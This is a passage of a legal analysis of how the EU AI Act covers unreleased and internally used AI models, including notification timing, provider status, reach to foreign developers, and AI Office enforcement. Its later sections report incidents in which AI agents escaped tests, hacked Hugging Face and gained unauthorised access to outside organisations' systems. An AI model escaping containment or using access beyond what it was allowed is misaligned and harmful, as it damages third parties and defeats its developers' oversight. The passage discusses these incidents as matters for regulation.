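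The Act could still cover the teacher even if it and the student are separate models. Making the student is probably essential to providing it, so the teacher may fit the Commission's example of internal processes. That argument has the weaknesses already discussed. It wouldn't be needed if the two networks were one model, because selling the student would then be enough to place that model on the market.

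### Notice before training

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission when a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The notice is due without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because they plan training and reserve computing power in advance (Recital 112).

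The European Commission concludes that developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notice period begins. If it is below, the developer has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute. A developer planning a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to give notice at first, but does if it later decides to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

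The compute total includes pre-training, fine-tuning, and the generation of private training data. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments with training data, and exploratory research that only teaches the developer's staff how to train more efficiently. In the draft, the AI Office asked only for an advance estimate of pre-training compute, because developers may not yet know how much they will use later. The final version gives the Commission a fuller figure but requires more guesswork, so the Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%.

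Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that it means to release in the Union. This is five times the threshold. The developer can estimate the pre-training part with a formula from the AI Office's draft, which multiplies the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text) and then by six. With 350 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the result is:

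6 × (3.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer expects to use another 0.8 × 10^25 for later training, including private training data. The total is 5.0 × 10^25. Even if this is 30% too high, the model will use 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold. If pre-training takes 84 days at a steady pace, the dates might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Event | Consequence on the Commission's approach |
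|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer completes its estimate | It knows that the model will cross the threshold |
| 15 March | Two weeks have passed | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 1 April | Pre-training starts | The model's lifecycle begins |
| 21 April | Compute passes 10^25 FLOP | The Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and the systemic-risk duties begin |
| 15 September | The developer releases the model | It places the model on the market |

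The notification must give the estimate, rounded to two significant figures ("5.0 × 10^25 FLOP"), and explain how the developer calculated it, including any approximations. It doesn't have to include safety tests, which would be impossible before the model exists. If the developer waited until the model crossed the threshold and then took two weeks, it would notify the Commission on 5 May, more than seven weeks late.

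In practice, it is less clear when the two weeks start. The developer may reserve chips in January, approve a budget in February and finish its calculation in March. In the Commission's view, the period starts once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. A developer that knows in January that the run will be several times over the threshold shouldn't wait for an exact figure.

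The developer can also argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk, but this doesn't suspend its duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts, they end when the developer learns of the decision.

### Who counts as a provider before release

Article 52(1) requires the "provider" to notify the Commission, but under Article 3(3) a company becomes a model's provider by developing the model and placing that model on the market. On 15 March, the developer in the example hasn't started training. Taken literally, the definition would mean that nobody has to give notice of a new model before release, since nobody is its provider yet.

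The literal reading can't be quite right, because the words "becomes known that it will be met" would then matter only for released models that their developers plan to train further. Recital 112 clearly covers notice during the original training as well. Article 54 is stronger evidence because it is binding. It requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative *before* they place a model on the market, so "provider" must sometimes include a company that has yet to release its model.

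A developer that plans a release easily fits this wider meaning. The European Commission takes this view in its FAQ, where it expects notice of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". The developer in the example should therefore notify by 15 March, even though the release is six months away.

The position is less clear if the developer hasn't decided whether to release the model, perhaps because it wants to see how capable the model is first. The guidelines don't address this case. A court should treat release as planned if it is a realistic outcome of the project, which a company that sells its other large models would find hard to deny. A developer could argue that it isn't a future provider until it decides to release the model, and that the two weeks should start then. But almost any developer could then postpone notice by leaving the formal decision until the end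 of training, which would defeat the purpose of early notification. Giving notice takes little effort, so an undecided developer has good reason to do it.

If a developer has ruled out release, it can no longer be treated as a future provider. The Commission's FAQ has a broader sentence telling providers to notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk", but that sentence still refers to providers, and the same FAQ explains that the duties apply to companies that place a model on the Union market. Selling other models does not change this, because Article 3(3) refers to developing a model and placing that same model on the market.

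If internal use counts as placing on the market, a developer that plans to give the model to its staff in the Union is a future provider and would have to notify the Commission before training, even if no customer will ever use the model. The French developer with the coding agent for 500 employees would have had to do this long before those employees received the agent. If internal use doesn't count, a developer that plans only internal use has no duty to notify unless it later decides to release the model. The two weeks should then run from that decision, provided that the developer had honestly ruled out release before.

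### Whether the duties bind at once

Duties that apply before release seem to conflict with Article 2(8), which excludes pre-release development from the whole Act. The exception in Article 3(63) adds to this conflict, because if a model in development isn't yet a general-purpose model, it can't yet be one with systemic risk.

One solution is to read the early duties as binding a future provider at once. The European Commission seems to favour this, since it requires compliance from the moment a model meets the condition for systemic risk. One could also argue that Article 52(1) is the more specific rule and should prevail over a general exclusion. Continuous risk assessment would also have little meaning if it began only after training. But Article 2(8) is worded broadly and contains no exception for models with systemic risk.

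The other solution is that the duties become enforceable only on release, but then also cover what the developer did earlier. Under recital 97, the exception for research and development doesn't affect the obligation to comply "when, following such activities, a model is placed on the market". Product law often works this way. A toy manufacturer has to assess a toy's safety before selling it, but doesn't breach that duty if it abandons the toy without an assessment. On this view, a developer that neglects risks during training breaches the Act only if it then releases the model.

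The difference matters if something goes wrong during training. Suppose that in June thieves copy the model in the example because the developer protected it badly. If the duties apply at once, the developer has already breached its duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity and must report the theft as a serious incident. If they apply only on release, the developer isn't answerable under the Act until September, or ever if it cancels the release because of the theft, although the stolen model is just as dangerous.

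That is a bad result, but it follows more naturally from Article 2(8) than the alternative does. Notification is different because Article 52(1) itself sets a deadline that can fall before release, and a notice that arrives with the finished product can't serve as an early warning. Requiring a developer to send the Commission a number also doesn't regulate how the developer conducts its research. The most convincing compromise is therefore that a developer planning a release must notify the Commission at once, while the duties in Article 55 become enforceable on release and then also cover the model's earlier development. The difference may be smaller in practice, since the Commission encourages developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training.

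Under the compromise, a developer has no duties for a model it never places on the market. If ordinary use by staff counts as placing on the market, the developer becomes answerable on the first day of that use, including for risks it should have dealt with during training.

Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* voluntarily accept earlier duties. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess risks throughout development and to confirm their safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In the example, a signatory that gave notice on 15 March would need a confirmed framework by 12 April, nine days before the model crossed the threshold.

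## Developers outside the Union, and how the rules could be enforced

Most companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese. The Act can still apply to them, because Article 2(1)(a) covers providers whether they are established in the Union or in a third country. Whether it does depends on the model's connection to the Union. A released model is connected through its European customers, while an unreleased one may be connected through an office in Dublin or a file that somebody emails to that office, or may have no connection.

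### Staff and servers abroad

If the company in the Dublin example closed its Irish office, had all its staff and servers in California, and sent nothing the model produces to Europe, the Act wouldn't apply on any of the competing readings. Even the broad reading of "placing on the market" requires use on the Union market. The integration rule applies only if the company puts a system into service, which for a company's own use means use "in the Union".

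The model could still harm Europeans if criminals stole it or its developer lost control of it. The definition of systemic risk covers such effects on the Union market, but Article 2 doesn't apply the Act because of them. Pistillo acknowledges these jurisdictional limits and doesn't argue for covering a model with no link to the Union.

### An office in the Union and servers elsewhere

If the company keeps its Dublin office but runs the model in Texas, it is less obvious where its programmers use the model. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". The better view is that the programmers use the model where they work. Recital 97 counts APIs as a way to place a model on the market and doesn't mention where the servers are, though a European who pays for API access may also be sending requests to Texas. On that view, the French developer with 500 employees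 in Paris would not escape the Act by moving its servers abroad.

Article 2(1)(b) also supports treating the user's location as relevant. It extends the Act to deployers established or located in the Union, wherever the system's provider is. Since the Act's definition of "deployer" doesn't exclude a developer's own use, Pistillo concludes that a foreign developer's EU staff could qualify as deployers when they use an internal coding agent.

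The employer is more accurately called the deployer, because employees use the agent under the employer's authority. If the programmers work for an Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary is a deployer established in the Union. If they work for a branch of the American company, a regulator would have to show that the company is "located" in the Union through that branch. A permanent office with staff is probably enough, but an American engineer using the agent while on holiday in Lisbon shouldn't be.

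If use is located where people work, a model running in a Finnish data centre for staff who all work in California is not being used in Finland, even though thieves could steal it there. The test also becomes harder to apply as agents need less supervision. If a researcher in California gives an agent in Finland a goal once a week and the agent does the rest, a court could plausibly locate the use in either place.

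### When only the outputs reach the Union

Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers in third countries if people use their AI system's output in the Union. According to recital 12, outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo applies this to automated AI research in four steps:

1. A foreign company develops a highly capable AI system outside the Union.
2. It uses the system there to speed up or automate its research.
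3. It shares the results with its staff in the Union.
4. Those employees use the results in their work.

On this reading, the Act covers the system even though nobody in the Union ever opens it. The argument fits the wording, but Recital 22 explains the provision as a way to prevent circumvention and refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, so a file that reaches Dublin by accident shouldn't count.

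The company may also be a deployer rather than a provider. Under Article 3(11), a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union", so use in California doesn't clearly qualify. The definition of "deployer" has no such territorial limit.

It is also unclear how indirect the use of an output can be and still count. Engineers in Dublin who install code written by the agent are using its output. If the agent discovers a better training method and the engineers apply a modified version a year later, the connection is much weaker. A court would have to set a limit, or almost everything the company made afterwards would count as the agent's output.

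The answer matters little for a coding or research agent, because the Act imposes almost no duties on such systems. It matters more for recruitment. If the company uses a tool in California to rank applicants for jobs in Dublin, it is using the tool's output in the Union, and the duties for high-risk systems will apply once they take effect in December 2027.

### Why these provisions don't bring in the model duties

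Articles 2(1)(b) and 2(1)(c) mention only AI systems. They can bring the coding tool within the Act, but they don't make anyone the provider of the model inside it. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply only to providers of models.

A regulator might try to use the integration rule to extend the Act's coverage from the system to the model. That works for the programmers in Dublin, if the rule covers a company's own use at all, because the company has put the tool into service in the Union. It doesn't work when only the system's outputs reach the Union, even if the Act covers the system for another reason, because the rule requires the company to put the system into service or make it available on the market.

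Pistillo uses the two provisions mainly as context and doesn't claim that they cover models directly. He argues that if the Act covers internal systems through their users and outputs, it would be inconsistent to leave out the powerful models inside them. But the legislators extended the rules for systems to users and outputs in the same paragraph that ties the rules for models to placing on the market, which makes it harder to treat the difference as an oversight.

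A developer could take advantage of this by blocking its Dublin staff from using the tool and having colleagues in California run the agent and send over the code. The programmers would get much of the same benefit, but the company would no longer be putting the tool into service in the Union.

The European Commission's example of internal processes might still cover such an arrangement if the code goes into a product. Under its wording, an effect on people's rights counts only if the people are in the Union, but the "third parties" who receive a product or service can be anywhere, so a literal reading would cover an unreleased model that writes code in Texas for an app sold only in Texas. Article 3(9) requires a making available on the *Union* market, so the example makes sense only if the product reaches customers in the Union.

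Even then, the model would count as placed on the Union market although nobody had supplied it or used it there. The Commission has a much weaker case than it has for the programmers in Dublin. The table summarises the position for a model with systemic risk that no outsider can use:

| Connection to the Union | Does the Act cover the system? | Do the model duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
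| EU staff use the tool, servers abroad | Yes | Yes, if the integration rule covers own use |
| EU staff receive only the output | Probably, under Article 2(1)(c) | Probably not |
| EU customers buy a product that the model helped to make | Possibly, if the product contains the system's output | Only on the Commission's example, and doubtful |

### Excluding the Union market

Under section 3.1.3 of the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that shares an unreleased model with one foreign partner normally becomes the model's provider once the partner supplies or uses a system containing it in the Union. The developer can avoid the resulting duties by excluding the model's distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover the model's integration into systems meant for the Union.

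If the partner uses the model in the Union anyway, the Commission treats the partner as the model's provider. Suppose an American developer gives its unreleased model to an American bank under a contract that forbids any use in the Union, and the bank builds an assistant on it for its Paris office. The bank would then have a model provider's duties, so it would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen and assess the systemic risks of a model it didn't train.

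This approach protects developers that genuinely stay out of Europe, but it fits the Act poorly. Under Article 3(3), a provider develops a model or has it developed, and the bank did neither. If a court followed that definition, the bank wouldn't be the provider, and the developer could argue that it wasn't one either, because it had forbidden the use. If that argument succeeded, the model would be in use in Paris with no one responsible for it under Articles 53 and 55, which is what the Commission wanted to prevent.

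The Commission doesn't explain what form the exclusion must take. A contract term should be enough if the developer checks and enforces it, but not if the developer knows that the partner's Paris office uses the model every day.

A developer can't rely on the exclusion while its own staff use the model in the Union. For example, a company whose programmers in Dublin work with its model would have to block their access before it could declare that the model is not for use in the Union.

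### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers, acting through the AI Office. Since August 2026 it has had four main powers:

- **Information (Article 91).** It can request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** It can test a model and require access to it.
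- **Measures (Article 93).** It can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines (Article 101).** It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access or giving misleading information can also lead to a fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company that sells nothing could be fined at most €15 million, although the Commission estimates that a training run at the systemic-risk threshold costs tens of millions. The threat of a fine is therefore weakest against a developer that keeps all its models in-house and is funded by investors. If that developer also has no assets in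 the Union, the Commission would struggle to collect even the €15 million.

The power to recall a model doesn't fit internal use well either. If a court accepted that the Dublin company had placed its model on the market, the Commission could try to make the company cut off its Irish staff's access. The staff in California could keep using the model, since Article 93 refers to making a model available on the Union market. An order to reduce the risk would achieve more, because better security against theft or stricter limits on what an agent may do would normally protect people everywhere.

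The Commission can also classify a model as one with systemic risk if its provider fails to notify the Commission. The provider's duties then run from when the model met the condition for systemic risk, not from the date of the decision, so a provider can't gain time by staying silent. The classification doesn't settle whether a company is a provider.

### A company that denies being the provider

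All four powers apply to providers. A developer that has never released a model can therefore respond to a request by arguing that it isn't the model's provider and that the Commission has no power to make the request. The circular definition of "provider" strengthens this defence, since a company has to place a model on the market to become one.

If a company could block an investigation just by denying that it is a provider, the Commission could never investigate the cases in which that status is disputed. A court would probably let the Commission ask questions to establish the company's status, such as who can use the model, where those people work and what they use it for. The Commission would find it harder to justify demanding to test the model itself before showing that the company is probably its provider. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported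 that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't clearly support that claim, at least for a model that its developer doesn't plan to release.

If a company refused to answer and the Court of Justice later found that internal use had made it a provider, the Commission could fine it both for the refusal and for failing to meet its duties as a provider. But Article 101 allows fines only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and a company that relied on a reasonable reading of an unclear law would have a good argument for a low fine or none.

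A company that already has other models on the EU market is in a different position, though more in practice than in law. Selling one model makes it the provider of that model, not of every model it trains. The Commission couldn't recall a harmless chatbot to punish its developer for refusing to discuss an unreleased model.

The Commission can, however, ask how the company made the chatbot. If an unreleased model generated the training data, monitored the training run or checks what customers type, the Commission may need to know about that model to judge whether the chatbot complies. A company that sells models in the EU also has revenue there to lose, and if it is based elsewhere, it normally needs a representative in the EU.

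If the unreleased model comes from the same pre-training run as a released one, the Commission doesn't need this indirect route. Under its broad view of a model's lifecycle, the company is already the provider of both versions, so all four powers apply.

In the guidelines, the European Commission announced implementing acts on how it will carry out evaluations and impose fines. Such rules could let a company dispute its status before it has to hand over a model. A related draft regulation, discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, concerns proceedings about AI systems.

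### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty providers received them. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

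Some of these questions concern what happens before release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests also cover testing by outsiders and monitoring after release.

The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after a series of accidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, but the Office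 sent the requests because it considered those documents insufficient. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

The accidents raise the question of whether the Act covers a model before release. Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed Commission official told Euronews "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack also affected customers in the EU. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

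Scannell has the better argument about whether an escape alone places a model on the market. Placing a model on the market requires someone to supply it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI didn't supply its agent to Hugging Face by losing control of it. The Commission compares such an accident to a virus escaping from a laboratory, but a laboratory doesn't supply a virus commercially by letting it escape. An effect on the Union market doesn't make a company a provider either.

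Article 2(1)(c) doesn't fill the gap. The agent's commands were output, and they affected customers in the Union, but it would be odd to say that the victims of an attack "used" that output. Even if they did, the provision would cover only the system, not the model.

The Commission has a stronger case if the model had another connection to the market. If it came from the same pre-training run as a released model, OpenAI was already its provider under the Commission's approach. If OpenAI released it afterwards, the duties could also cover how OpenAI had tested it. The Commission seems to rely on the first argument in its statement to Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", but this still assumes that the model has a provider.

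Experts are divided on the AI Office's powers over unreleased models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the powers it needs, although he described restriction and recall as powers over models "placed on the EU market". Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel said there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a provider can say it has shut down a model and now uses another one. That would be especially easy with an unreleased model, because no customer would notice the change.

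On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission declined to say which model versions are available in the EU. Which versions are available may be the most important fact in an enforcement case, since a version on the Union market clearly has a provider.

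Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). If the companies dispute that the Act applied, the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how far the AI Office's powers extend before a model is released.

As of 5 December 2026, no publicly reported request, proceeding or official statement appears to deal with a model that its developer permanently reserves for its own staff. The known cases concern accidents during testing. The AI Office is at least following the subject. In November it briefed the Act's advisory forum on the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

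### How the AI Office could learn of an unreleased model

A model that writes code in a private data centre is easy to overlook, whereas a company that is hacked will notice the attack. The most direct source of information about such a model is the developer's own notification, but this works only if the developer accepts that it is a provider or plans to become one. The companies most likely to dispute their status are therefore the least likely to notify.

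Companies that have signed the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a report on each model they release, which can reveal information about their other models. Pistillo quotes two relevant measures. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory describes the versions of the model that it makes available or uses, including how it uses the model to develop other models. Under Measure 7.3, it describes how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other models. A truthful report could therefore disclose an unreleased version, or a stronger internal model that is helping to improve the released one. Neither measure would reveal the models of a company that releases nothing.

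Providers that haven't signed the code have to tell the AI Office what other means they use to comply. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and access, because it will know less about their work.

Serious incident reports can reveal a model that nobody had notified the Commission about, but they too depend on the developer. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an accident in May 2026, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. If a report was required, the Commission must have regarded OpenAI as the provider of at least one of the models involved, even though the accident happened during testing. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company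 blog post.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the Commission a formal alert about a model that may pose systemic risk. The Commission can then investigate or classify the model. But the panel has no staff inside the laboratories, so it needs leads from other sources. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's members raised the concern in October that many incidents may go unreported.

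Whistleblowers could provide that lead. In August 2026 the Commission opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, alongside complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on other companies' models. The complaint channels are of little use for an unreleased model, because outsiders rarely know enough about it and no other company builds on it. An employee can report who uses the model, in which offices and for what work. The AI Office would need that evidence to show that testing has become ordinary use.

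Developers also publish a lot about their internal models. In the system cards for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Anthropic described its staff's use of the models before release, and OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by a model that nobody outside the company could use. These publications could justify a first request for information. But a system card usually appears when a model is released, and by then the company already has a provider's duties. A developer that wants to avoid questions about an internal model can also stop writing about it.
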